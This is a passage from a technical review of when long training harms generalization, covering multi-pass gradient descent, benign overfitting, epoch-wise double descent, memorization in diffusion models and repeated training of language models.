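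Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open how quickly the damage develops during the second pass. They also ask whether it can occur for linear predictors of limited length, whose training and expected losses are always close if the loss has a limited slope. Many standard models are linear predictors of this kind, so the result would be much less relevant in practice if the damage cannot occur for them.

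### Least-squares problems that need many passes

*Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems* (Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach, 2018) divides least-squares problems into easy ones, where one pass over the data achieves the best possible rate, and hard ones, where one pass is not enough to achieve it.

The balance that set the stopping time for kernel methods also explains this distinction. Suppose the curvatures fall as 1/iᵃ and the target has smoothness r in the sense of Yao and colleagues. At time t (the step size times the number of steps), the remaining initial error contributes about t^(−2r) to the excess loss and the noise about t^(1/a)/n. The two are equal at

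t = n^(a/(2ra + 1))

Steps above a certain size make the parameters diverge, so one pass can reach a time of order n at most. When 2ra + 1 is less than a, the best stopping time is later than that, so the run needs more than one pass to reach it.

For example, let a = 3 and r = 1/6. With 10,000 examples, the best time to stop is a million, or about 100 passes, where the excess loss is of order 0.01. After one pass the excess loss is about 0.05, nearly all of it from signal the model has not yet learned. The best number of passes grows as √n, so a larger data set needs more passes.

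Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues tested the prediction on simulated kernel regressions with 100 to 1,000 examples. One pass was enough for the two easy problems. For the two hard ones, the best number of steps grew faster than n, at close to the predicted rate, and the expected loss rose again with further training. They also fitted a linear model to MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, and found that the best number of passes increased with the number of examples. By their estimates (a = 1.7 and r = 0.18), this problem is barely in the hard category, so the formula predicts that the number of passes grows only as about n^0.05.

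*Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) proves upper and lower bounds of matching order for problems of this kind. In the example with a = 3 and r = 1/6, if the model has enough parameters, reused data is as good as fresh data, up to constant and logarithmic factors, for about √n passes.

With squared error, reusing an example creates the same dependence as in other convex problems, and the one-pass proof fails in the same way. But the run can be analysed another way because the gradient of the squared error is linear in the parameters. If each step draws its example at random from the training set, the parameters averaged over those draws equal those of full gradient descent on the training loss. Lin and Rosasco (2016), in *Optimal Rates for Multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Methods*, used this to treat a run of many passes as early-stopped gradient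 descent plus some sampling noise. Label noise enters the model axis by axis as the effective size grows, and the squared error has no kinks that could suddenly let noise in along a new direction.

In this analysis, limiting the number of passes regularizes the model, as a ridge penalty would. If θ⋆ has finite length and nothing more is known about the curvatures, 100 passes over 10,000 examples with steps of 0.0001 achieve the best rate, an excess loss of order 0.01. One pass with steps of 0.01 does equally well, because the step size times the number of steps is 100 in both cases. In the worst case for losses with kinks, the single pass still guarantees an excess loss of order 0.01, but the rate for the 100 passes is about 0.1.

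The two bodies of theory also make different assumptions about the distance to the population optimum. The one-pass guarantee of 1/√n assumes that θ⋆ lies within a fixed distance of the start. In the hard least-squares problems, r is below one half, so θ⋆ can have infinite norm, and one pass cannot get close enough to it. Further passes then remove more error from unlearned signal than they add through noise. They help much less when a single pass can reach θ⋆.

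If the number of parameters p stays fixed as the dataset grows, extra passes bring a limited gain and do no harm. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied linear regression with every curvature above a fixed minimum, using the best constant step size for each number of passes. At first, each extra pass over the same n examples helps nearly as much as a pass over n new ones. The benefit levels off beyond about log n passes, because the run has reached the excess loss of the training optimum, which is of order p/n. The gain is largely due to the constant step size, since with steps that shrink during training, a single pass already comes within a constant factor of that excess loss.

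## Models that fit every example: when training to the end does little harm

A model with more parameters than examples usually has infinitely many training optima. Each fits every training label exactly, including the noise, but their expected losses can differ greatly, so the harm from training to the end depends on which one the optimiser reaches. In some linear problems, gradient descent reaches one that predicts almost as well as the population optimum. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. In some neural networks, the expected loss rises while the network fits wrong labels and then falls again, so stopping at the first rise ends training too soon.

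### The training optimum nearest the start

A linear regression with two parameters can fit a single training example in many ways. If the inputs are (1, 1) and the label is 1, any θ whose coordinates add up to 1 fits exactly, including (1, 0), (3, −2) and (½, ½). The gradient of the loss is always a multiple of (1, 1), so gradient descent from zero moves along that direction and ends at (½, ½), the shortest vector that fits.

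The same happens with any number of examples. Every gradient of the squared error is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so gradient descent from zero stays in the space those inputs span. Only one training optimum lies in that space. Any other differs from it by a vector orthogonal to all the training inputs, which increases the norm without changing any training prediction. Gradient descent from zero therefore ends at the training optimum with the smallest norm. From any other start, it ends at the training optimum closest to that start.

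### How weak inputs absorb noise

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* when the smallest-norm solution predicts well even though it fits all the noise. The signal must lie in a few directions along which the inputs vary a lot, and there must be very many other directions, along which the inputs vary little, to absorb the noise.

Suppose each of 1,000 examples has ten strong inputs with variance 1 and a million weak inputs with variance 0.00001, all independent and normal. The label is the sum of the ten strong inputs plus noise with variance 1. The weak inputs carry no information about the label, but together they identify each example. The squared length of one example's weak inputs is about 10, while the inner product of two different examples' weak inputs is typically about 0.01.

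Suppose the strong coefficients are right and the model is off by ε on one training label. Adding ε/10 times that example's weak inputs to the parameters corrects the prediction and changes the prediction for any other example by only about 0.001ε. A thousand such corrections with random signs change the prediction for a new example by about 0.03 in total, which raises the expected loss by 0.001.

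The weak inputs also fit a little of the signal. They affect the strong coefficients as a ridge penalty of 0.01 would (the total variance of the weak inputs divided by the number of examples). This shrinks the strong coefficients by about 1% and adds another 0.001 to the excess loss. The noise in the ten strong coefficients adds 0.010, as it would in ordinary least squares. The total excess loss is about 0.012, compared with 0.010 for someone who knew which ten inputs mattered and used only those.

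This training optimum has a squared length of about 110, compared with 10 for θ⋆. Nearly all the extra length lies along weak directions, where it hardly affects predictions.

### The two effective ranks

Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along the axes of the expected loss. These are the curvatures from the least-squares formulas, now for the whole distribution. Bartlett and colleagues describe the directions after the first k with two effective ranks:

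rₖ = (sₖ₊₁ + sₖ₊₂ + …) / sₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (sₖ₊₁ + sₖ₊₂ + …)² / (sₖ₊₁² + sₖ₊₂² + …)

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. If a few directions hold most of the variance, both are smaller. Rₖ is never below rₖ.

The smaller rank sets the boundary between strong and weak directions. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a certain constant times n. If k* is a small enough fraction of n, the noise adds the following to the average excess loss, up to constant factors:

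σ²·(k*/n + n/R), where R is Rₖ at k = k*

The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients, and n/R is the error from fitting the rest of the noise in the weak directions. In the example, k* is 10 and R is a million, so the two terms are 0.01 and 0.001.

The fitted model must also preserve the signal. Bartlett and colleagues show that it does if r₀, the total variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction, is small compared with n. In the example, r₀ is 20. Overfitting is benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R all go to zero as n grows. The weak directions must therefore far outnumber the examples but have little total variance.

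### Spectra that do not qualify

Many common spectra do not meet these conditions. If the curvatures fall as 1/i², rₖ is only about k, so it reaches the order of n only when k does. The noise then adds at least a constant fraction of σ² to the expected loss, however many examples there are. For normal inputs and large n, it adds about σ², which makes the squared error about twice the lowest achievable.

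Equal curvatures fail for a different reason. If all p inputs are normal with variance 1, the noise adds σ²n/(p − n − 1) on average. The smallest-norm solution also misses a fraction 1 − n/p of the signal, measured by squared length. With 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the two costs are:

| Parameters | Excess loss from noise | Share of the signal missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 10.1 | 9% |
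| 2,000 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

When the number of parameters p is barely above the number of examples n, the model has little freedom in how it fits the labels, and fitting them takes very large coefficients. With 100 parameters per example, the noise is harmless, but the model loses almost all of the signal because no direction is strong enough to stand out from the others.

For a fixed spectrum with infinitely many directions, overfitting is benign only in a narrow range of decay rates. Bartlett and colleagues show that it is benign when the curvatures are proportional to 1/(i·ln²(i + 1)), but that 1/i raised to any power above 1 falls too fast. Many more spectra work in finite dimensions. Even if the original curvatures fall exponentially, adding a little independent noise to every input coordinate can make overfitting benign. This requires the number of coordinates to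 grow faster than the number of examples, n, and the total variance of the added noise to be small compared with n but not exponentially small.

The theorem assumes that the components of the inputs along the axes are independent. Very wide networks behave almost linearly in their parameters but violate this assumption, so Bartlett and colleagues do not claim that the result explains deep learning.

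### A stopped run can still be better

In the example with a million weak inputs, gradient flow learns the strong coefficients at a rate of about 1 and fits the leftover noise at a rate of about 0.01. By time 7, it has almost finished learning the strong coefficients but has fit only 7% of the leftover noise. The excess loss is then about 0.011, slightly below the 0.012 at the end of training.

The least-squares guarantee that stopping early helps on average if the stop is late enough can fail when there are more parameters than examples, because part of the initial error never decays. In the regression with one training example, let θ⋆ be (1, 0), so the label has no noise, and let the two inputs have population variances 1 and 0.25. The path from zero runs through the points (a, a), where the excess loss is (1 − a)² + 0.25a². This loss falls all the way to the end of the path at a = ½, and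 it would still do so if the labels had a little noise.

If the variance of the second input is 4 instead, the excess loss is lowest at a = 0.2, where it is 0.80, and rises to 1.25 by the end of the path. Stopping early therefore helps even though there is no noise to fit. For a θ⋆ with no preferred direction, these effects cancel on average, and stopping before the end, if late enough, again lowers the average excess loss whenever the labels are noisy.

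### Boosting reaches a worse optimum

Other training methods reach other optima. Boosting builds a prediction from a large collection of simple models, called base learners. At each step, it slightly increases the weight of the base learner that correlates most strongly with the current errors. With tiny steps and a fixed collection of p base learners, it ends at the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights among those that fit every example.

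Su, Li and Liu (2026), in *When Does ℓ2-Boosting Overfit Benignly?*, calculated how much noise increases this solution's loss when all base learners are independent and have equal variance. When p is much larger than n, the excess loss due to noise is of order σ²/log(p/n), compared with σ²n/p for the smallest-norm solution. With 1,000 base learners per example, and ignoring constants, these are 0.14σ² and 0.001σ². Halving the excess loss for boosting requires squaring p/n, which means a million base learners per example.

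The difference arises because gradient descent spreads the noise thinly over all p weights, while boosting concentrates it in at most n of them, which become large enough to distort new predictions. Adding a few strong directions that carry the signal does not change the logarithmic rate. Su and colleagues derived these rates for a fixed collection of base learners, whereas popular boosting software grows new decision trees during training.

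They also propose a stopping rule. The largest correlation between any base learner and the remaining errors never increases during training. Boosting should stop when it falls to

2σ·√(2c·log p / n)

where c is a constant above 1. This is twice a level that correlations with pure noise are unlikely to exceed. With σ = 1, c = 2, 10,000 examples and a million base learners, the threshold is about 0.15. Su and colleagues call the rule tuning-free, but it requires the noise level, which a user would have to estimate. Its best guarantee also assumes that the sum of absolute weights at the stop is at most a constant times that of the true weights. They could not derive this condition from their other assumptions.

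### Test error that falls twice

In neural networks, the error on new examples can fall, rise and fall again during a single training run. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) named this epoch-wise double descent in *Deep Double Descent*. They trained versions of ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs for up to 4,000 epochs, after giving 20% of the training images a random wrong label. They measured the test error against the correct labels.

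How the test error changed during training depended on the size of the network. In small networks, which could not fit all the training labels, it fell throughout. In medium-sized networks, which could barely fit them, it fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. In large networks, it first fell, then rose as the network came close to fitting every training label, and then fell again. In some of these runs with 10% wrong labels, it ended below its first minimum.

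Nakkiran and colleagues explained all three patterns with one quantity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Longer training raises this number. They hypothesized that more training helps when the number is well below or well above the size of the training set, and may do harm when the two are close. They concluded that early stopping helps only in a relatively narrow range of cases. They acknowledged that the hypothesis is informal because it does not specify how wide the harmful range is.

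This effect depends heavily on wrong labels. None of the networks that Nakkiran and colleagues trained on clean image labels showed a second descent over epochs. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found, in experiments and in a solvable model, that the second descent occurs only if the share of wrong labels exceeds a critical level. The network must also be large enough. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) trained convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, and only those wide enough to fit the training set showed a second descent within 4,000 epochs.

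A newer experiment suggests that being able to fit every label is not enough to ensure that training to the end does little harm. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained fully connected networks with two, four and six hidden layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. The largest network learned only the correctly labelled images for the first 100 epochs. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000, when it started to fall again. The other two networks trained for a million epochs and eventually fitted the training set about as well, but their test loss did not fall a second time. It rose in the smallest network and levelled off in the middle one.

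Kubo and colleagues also compared how the networks process correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class. In the two larger networks, the average activations for the two groups moved apart during training, most of all in the layers near the output. The activations for correctly classified test images stayed close to those for correctly labelled training images. Kubo and colleagues therefore suggest that one part of the network learns the real pattern while the rest stores the wrong labels. This resembles the division between strong and weak directions in linear regression. But the activations separated in the middle network too, which had no second descent, so separation alone cannot cause the second descent.

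### Parts of a model that learn at different speeds

A second descent can occur even when the model cannot fit every example. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, showed that it can happen in ordinary least squares with far more examples than parameters. Each axis of least squares has its own U-shaped error curve, with a minimum at that axis's best stopping time. If two of these times are far apart and both axes carry a lot of signal, the sum of the curves has two minima.

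For example, let a steep axis have curvature 1 and a start 1 away from θ⋆, and let a shallow axis have curvature 0.01 and a start 10 away. With σ²/n = 0.5, the excess loss develops as follows:

| Time | Steep axis | Shallow axis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.40 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| 110 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| End of training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

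The total rises after time 1.1 because the model is fitting noise along the steep axis while it has hardly begun to learn along the shallow one. It falls again once the model learns the part of the signal that lies along the shallow axis.

This account suggests fixing the problem by making the axes learn at the same speed. If the shallow axis had a step size 100 times as large, both curves would reach their minimum at time 1.1, and the total there would be 0.67 instead of 0.83. Heckel and Yilmaz tried the same idea on networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. In a five-layer convolutional network, the final layer learned faster than the others. Giving that layer a smaller step size removed the second descent and lowered the best test error. In ResNet18, reducing the step size for the later half of the layers also removed the second descent.

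These experiments are good evidence that unequal learning speeds contribute to double descent in networks. The supporting theory is weaker, because for networks Heckel and Yilmaz prove only an upper bound on the error, and only when the network has two layers and is extremely wide. *A Dynamic View of the Double Descent* (Borkar, 2025) offers a related explanation, in which training combines a fast and a slow process. Kubo and colleagues object that differences in speed do not explain why a network predicts well after it has fitted the wrong labels. Something must also keep the stored noise from affecting new predictions, as the weak inputs do in linear regression.

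### Stopping at the first rise

In the example with two axes, a rule that stops when the held-out loss first rises would end training at about time 1.1, with an excess loss of 1.31. This is worse than training to the end, which gives 1.00, and much worse than stopping at the best time, which gives 0.83. A larger held-out set would not help, because the population loss also rises at that point.

A safer procedure is to continue training past the rise in held-out loss and keep the parameters that gave the lowest held-out loss over the whole run, but this can require much longer training. In the largest network of Kubo and colleagues, the test loss began to rise after about 100 epochs, and the second descent started only after 70 times as many. Training the smaller networks for a million epochs would not have produced a second descent. Even when a second descent occurs, the end of the run is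 not necessarily the best place to stop. *Unified Neural Network Scaling Laws and Scale-time Equivalence* (2024) shows with a linear model that the best time can be either midway or at the end.

Double descent also occurs across model sizes, when a larger network does worse than a smaller one and a still larger one does better. A well-chosen stopping time usually prevents this, because training ends before the network fits the noise. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) gives this as one reason double descent has little practical relevance. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception: for a family of ResNets trained on clean labels from the 100-class data set CIFAR-100, the peak in test error remained even with the best stopping time.

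In grokking, a more extreme case of late improvement, a network fits its training set perfectly, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly improves. Power and colleagues first reported it in Transformers (the architecture behind most language models) trained on small mathematical tasks. Kubo and colleagues cite later reports from image classification and language-model pre-training. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) points out that such improvements contradict the usual practice of early stopping. The training error is already zero, and the held-out loss may show no sign that more training will help. One explanation is that large initial weights let the network fit the training set quickly but delay its progress towards a solution that works on new examples.

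### Two-layer networks that learn the signal and then lose it

Training to the end can also undo what a network has learned. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) analyses networks with m hidden units, trained by gradient flow on squared error. Each example has d normally distributed inputs, and its label is a nonlinear function of their projection onto a single direction, plus noise. The number of examples grows in proportion to md, roughly the number of parameters. In the paper's main illustration, the network has about three parameters per example, enough to fit every label.

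If the output weights start small, training goes through three phases:

| Time | Training loss | Expected loss | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to order 1 | Falls | Falls equally | Learns the direction that determines the label |
| Between 1 and m | Falls slowly | Stays about the same | Output weights begin to grow |
| Order m and later | Falls to zero | Rises | Fits the noise and loses the direction |

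The network fits the noise much later than the signal because fitting the noise requires output weights of order √m. These weights start at order 1, and once the network has learned the signal, they grow at a rate of only about 1/m. For wide networks, the best time to stop is the end of the first phase, but the exact moment matters little because the expected loss hardly changes until times of order m. Montanari and Urbani find that wider networks start to overfit later if the number of examples grows with the width.

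In the linear example, fitting the noise left the strong coefficients almost unchanged. In these networks, by contrast, the hidden weights that encode the signal become less aligned with it as they fit the noise, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. The final network predicts no better than a kernel method whose similarity function was chosen without looking at the data. Overfitting therefore does harm here, even though the network has more parameters than examples and learns the signal first.

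Starting with large output weights is even worse. The network can then fit the noise without increasing those weights, and it skips some or all of the phase in which it would learn the relevant direction. No choice of stopping time can make up for that. In the case Montanari and Urbani work out, the expected loss falls only to that of the best linear approximation to the target.

Most of these results come from a statistical physics method that replaces the network's errors with random functions that are easier to analyse. In simulations with 200 inputs, real networks trained by stochastic gradient descent followed the predicted curves closely. Montanari and Urbani also prove, without the approximation, that the gap between training loss and expected loss stays small at times well below m^(1/4). This confirms that wider networks overfit later, but the proven delay is much shorter than the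 predicted delay of order m.

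## Diffusion models: a training optimum that copies the training set

Diffusion models generate images and other data. A diffusion model with the lowest possible training loss can only reproduce its training examples, so a useful one must have a higher training loss. Stopping training early is one way to achieve this. Some regression models, by contrast, predict well even after fitting every training label exactly.

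### The exact training optimum

During training, the learner adds random noise to examples and a network learns to remove it. To generate a new image, a sampler starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. The direction of each step depends on the score, the gradient of the log density of the noisy data, which points towards more probable images.

Let v be the variance of the noise and D(y) the network's estimate of the clean example behind a noisy input y. The training loss at this noise level is

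L̂(D) = (1/n) · Σᵢ E‖D(xᵢ + √v·ξ) − xᵢ‖², where ξ is standard normal noise

and the corresponding score is (D(y) − y)/v.

If D can be any function, the minimum has a closed form, which *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) derives. The squared error at a given y is lowest when D(y) is the average of the clean examples that could have produced y, weighted by how likely each is to have done so. The training set offers only n candidates, so

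D̂(y) = w₁(y)·x₁ + … + wₙ(y)·xₙ, with wᵢ(y) proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2v)

The score corresponding to D̂ is the empirical score, which is the exact score of the training points blurred by noise. The population optimum is the same kind of average, taken over the whole distribution instead of the n training examples.

A sampler that follows the empirical score ends at a training example. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain this as a feedback loop. The closer the sample comes to one training example, the more weight that example has in the score's average over the training set, and the more strongly the score pulls the sample towards it.

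### Two training points

Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, works out the smallest case, with one dimension and training points at −1 and +1. The weighted average is then tanh(y/v), and the empirical score is

ŝ(y) = (tanh(y/v) − y)/v

At low noise, tanh(y/v) is close to +1 for almost any positive y and to −1 for almost any negative y. The sampler lowers v gradually to zero and moves y by half the score per unit of variance removed. The distance to the nearer training point then shrinks in proportion to √v and reaches zero when v does.

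Suppose the sample is at 0.3 when v is 0.1. The score there is about +7. The sample moves to 0.65 by v = 0.025 and to 0.93 by v = 0.001, and it ends at exactly 1. Every path that starts above zero ends at +1, and every path that starts below zero ends at −1.

Now suppose the two training points came from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1. The true score is −y/(1 + v), which at the same point is −0.27. It has the opposite sign and is about 25 times smaller in magnitude. With this score, the sampler would end at 0.29, which is not in the training set.

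The training optimum is unbiased in the sense that, averaged over possible training sets, the copying model generates exactly the population distribution, because each training example is a draw from that distribution. But as with the mean of ten draws, being unbiased is not a reason to train to the end, since any single copying model only reproduces its training examples.

The copying model also has a high expected loss. Given a new image with very little noise, D̂ returns something close to the nearest training image, so its error does not shrink with the noise, whereas the population optimum makes almost no error. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses a linear model of the score and finds that the expected loss of the training optimum explodes as the noise goes to zero. Stopping training after a time of order 1/v prevents this.

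### Copying in a network trained on faces

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured when a real network begins to copy its training images. They trained a U-Net with about 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 celebrity face photographs from the CelebA collection, reduced to 32 by 32 grey pixels. A U-Net is a convolutional network that compresses an image and then restores it to full size. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a constant step size and batches of up to 512 images.

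At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 images and measured quality and copying separately. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images in the feature space of an image classifier. A lower FID is better. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

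The FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. It then stayed flat, with no copies among the generated images, until about 300 steps per training image. From then on the share of copies rose. The first time is constant and the second is proportional to n, so the window between them widens as the training set grows:

| Training images | Good samples from | Copying from | Window |
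|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,000 steps | 38,000 steps | None |
| 1,024 | 100,000 steps | 307,000 steps | 207,000 steps |
| 8,192 | 100,000 steps | 2.5 million steps | 2.4 million steps |
| 32,768 | 100,000 steps | 9.8 million steps | 9.7 million steps |

By this arithmetic, the window exists only for training sets of more than about 330 images. One run with 1,024 images fits the prediction well. After 190,000 steps, inside the window, none of the generated images were copies of training images, and the FID was 35.1. After 1.62 million steps, 47.2% were copies.

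The evidence is weaker for the largest set. Its run lasted 11 million steps, only slightly past the predicted onset, and ended with the held-out loss still close to the training loss.

In the smaller sets, the two losses separated some time before copies appeared. The time of separation was also proportional to n. A rising held-out loss therefore gives advance warning of copying, at least at the low noise level where Bonnaire and colleagues measured it.

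### Why copying starts late

The empirical score has a smooth part, which it shares with the true score, and a sharp part around each training example. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first. In the two-point example, a partly trained network might match the true score's gentle slope but not the empirical score's jump at zero.

Chen calculated what happens if a straight ramp replaces that jump, as it roughly does in small networks trained with a penalty on the weights. With one choice of ramp, the sample at 0.3 ends at 0.44 instead of 1. An imperfect score can thus produce samples between the training points, although Chen's ramp comes from the weight penalty, not from early stopping.

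The delay grows with n because each example makes up only 1/n of the training loss. A change to the score that helps only near one training image has a correspondingly weak gradient, while a change that helps on all images keeps its full strength. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, made this precise for kernel regression. The time needed to fit the sharp part around one example is at least of order

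n/σ^ν

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ν depends on the kernel (1 for very wide networks with standard ReLU units). The time needed to learn the smooth part does not depend on n.

Bonnaire and colleagues reached the same conclusion for a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer and normally distributed data. Training such a network is a least-squares problem with fast and slow directions. When the network has far more parameters than examples, the directions form two well-separated groups. The network learns the true score along the fast directions and fits the details of the sample along the slow ones.

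### Repetition and batch size

A simpler explanation for the delay is that a network may start to copy an image once it has processed it often enough. With batches of 512, 300 steps per image means that each image has appeared about 154,000 times, whatever the size of the set.

To test this, Bonnaire and colleagues trained on sets of 128 to 512 images and used the whole set at every step, so each image appeared once per step whatever the size of the set. Copying still began later in the larger sets, in proportion to the number of images, n. If it began after 300 steps per image in the set, for example, each image would by then have appeared 38,400 times in the smallest set and 153,600 times in the largest. The number of repetitions alone therefore cannot determine when copying begins.

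The effect of batch size, however, is unsettled. Favero and colleagues report that the onset hardly changed between small batches and the full training set. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, varied the batch size from 16 to 128 and found that doubling it halved the number of steps before the held-out loss separated from the training loss. In their runs, the onset came after a fixed number of passes through the training set. If this also held for full batches, where each step is one pass, the onset would come at the same step for every set size, which contradicts the experiment with faces.

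Marion and Wu used Adam, while Bonnaire and colleagues used plain gradient steps with momentum. This difference may not explain the conflict, because Favero and colleagues found that Adam shifts the onset only by a constant factor. In all three studies, the onset is proportional to n at a fixed batch size. A stopping time measured at one batch size may be wrong at another.

### Wider networks and the limit on copying

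Bonnaire and colleagues also varied the width of the U-Net, from 1 million to 16 million parameters. Doubling the width halved both the training time needed to produce good samples and the time before the network began copying training images. With 1,024 training images, the widest network should therefore produce good samples from about 50,000 steps and copies from about 150,000. The interval between the two is half as long, but the training-set size at which it first appears stays about the same.

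If the training set is large enough for a given network, the network cannot represent the empirical score. The training optimum within the model class is then smoother than the empirical score, and no amount of training leads to wholesale copying. In the network with a random first layer, this happens above one training example per hidden unit, although some overfitting remains.

For the U-Nets, Bonnaire and colleagues could only find lower bounds on the threshold. They found the smallest training set that gave no copies when training stopped as soon as the samples were good, and again when it ran three and eight times as long. The required size rose with training time. They expect it to level off at the true threshold, but their runs do not show where.

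Without such a limit, a model that learned the empirical score exactly would avoid copying its training images only if the training set were enormous. Bonnaire and colleagues cite a result that the number of training images, n, would have to grow exponentially with the dimension, which is 1,024 even for these small images.

### Architecture and step size as rival explanations

Kamb and Ganguli attribute originality to the architecture. In a convolutional network, each output pixel depends only on a surrounding patch, and the same rule applies everywhere in the image. They derive the best score function under these two constraints. Sampling with it produces new images made of patches from different training images, and a patch can appear in a different position from the one it had in its training image.

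After the patch size was calibrated, the formula closely predicted the individual outputs of trained convolutional networks, with a median r² of about 0.94 to 0.96 on four data sets. The fit fell to 0.77 on small photographs when the network also had attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image.

This is strong evidence about how those networks create images. It cannot be the whole explanation for U-Nets with attention, because the ones in the face experiment copied training images when trained long enough.

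Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues reported an experiment that also seemed to favour architecture in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023). They trained pairs of U-Nets on separate sets of faces and gave both networks the same starting noise. With up to 100 images per set, each network copied its own training images. With 100,000, the two produced nearly identical new faces, so the result hardly depended on which set a network was trained on. They concluded that the networks' built-in biases suit photographs.

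Favero and colleagues repeated the comparison during training, with only 2,048 faces per set. The two networks again generated nearly identical images at first, but their outputs diverged as each began to copy its own training set. Agreement between networks therefore does not require 100,000 images if training stops before copying begins. However, the early images were less coherent, so stopping early did not make up for having less data.

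Another explanation is that the optimiser takes steps too large to settle at the empirical score. Gradient descent with step size η is unstable at any minimum whose curvature exceeds about 2/η, and the empirical score is very steep at low noise. Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) proved in *Taking a Big Step* that, for one-dimensional data and two-layer networks, stochastic gradient descent cannot settle arbitrarily close to the empirical score unless the step size shrinks with the noise variance. In a test with ten training points in the plane, a step size of 0.05 gave samples close to the training points, while a step size of 2 gave samples spread more like a normal distribution fitted to those points.

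Marion and Wu, who were both involved in that proof, later found that larger steps in U-Nets delayed copying relative to the amount of training and improved the best image quality, but did not prevent copying when training continued. This suggests that large steps are not the main protection in practice. Marion and Wu now think early stopping, combined with an onset of copying proportional to n, largely explains why large diffusion models do not copy wholesale.

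### Larger models and harder data

The proportionality has held in much larger networks. Favero and colleagues trained a model with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs. A fit to sets of at most 2,048 images predicted the onset for 16,384 to within 12%. When training on the largest set was stopped at the onset, the model had an FID of 5.4 and produced no copies. Favero and colleagues found the same pattern when fine-tuning the image generator Stable Diffusion and in a diffusion model for text.

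Marion and Wu confirmed the proportionality on CIFAR-10 with a network of about 93 million parameters. They also found that FID is a poor detector of copying, because it was almost the same whether they compared the generated images with training images or held-out ones, even after the network had begun to copy.

Partway through some runs, the FID against both sets rose and then fell again, while the training loss stayed low. Marion and Wu could not explain this, and they did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

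*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) predicts a bad intermediate phase in very wide networks that behave almost linearly in their parameters. The training loss becomes tiny long before the model starts copying, and in between the model generates neither the true distribution nor the training set. The fact that a model isn't copying therefore doesn't show that it is still good.

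The time to good samples depends on the data. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained diffusion models on patterns of 36 black or white cells. The cells were divided into groups, and the hidden rule was that each group had an even number of cells of one colour. With n training examples, copying began after about 35·n^1.14 steps, regardless of group size. For 4,096 examples that is about 110 steps per example, compared with 300 in the face experiment, so the constant differs between set-ups.

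Learning the rule took about 1,000 steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. For groups of six, a model trained on 2,048 examples began copying them before it learned the rule, but a model trained on 4,096 learned the rule first. None of the models learned the rule for groups of nine or more within a million steps. If the pattern is too hard for the amount of data, every stopping time gives either invalid samples or copies.

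### Images that the network copies first

A single onset time for the whole training set hides differences between images. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) recorded when each training example first appeared in the model's output. Typical examples appeared earlier, on average, than rare ones, even though each was in the training set only once.

Duplicates are a greater danger. Bonnaire and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Stable Diffusion can reproduce some of its training images, even though its training set is far too large for the model to copy all of it. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) notes that an image that occurs m times has m times the weight in the empirical distribution. If the time when a model starts copying an image depends on that image's share of the training loss, as the kernel argument suggests, it should start copying the repeated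 image about m times sooner. In the set of 32,768 faces, the network would then start copying an image repeated 100 times after about 100,000 steps, just when it first generates good images.

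## Language models trained repeatedly on the same text

The diffusion models in the face experiment went through their training images many thousands of times. For years, developers trained large language models on nearly all of their text only once and stopped when the computing budget ran out. Text is now becoming scarce relative to compute, so developers repeat it and can again train for too long. Extra epochs first lower the expected loss and then raise it. In published experiments, the turning point ranges from 4 epochs to several hundred.

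A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is minus the log-probability of the token that follows. Most long passages occur only once in the training text. At the training optimum, a sufficiently flexible network would therefore put all its probability on the token that followed each passage. Its expected loss would be infinite, as in logistic regression on separable data.

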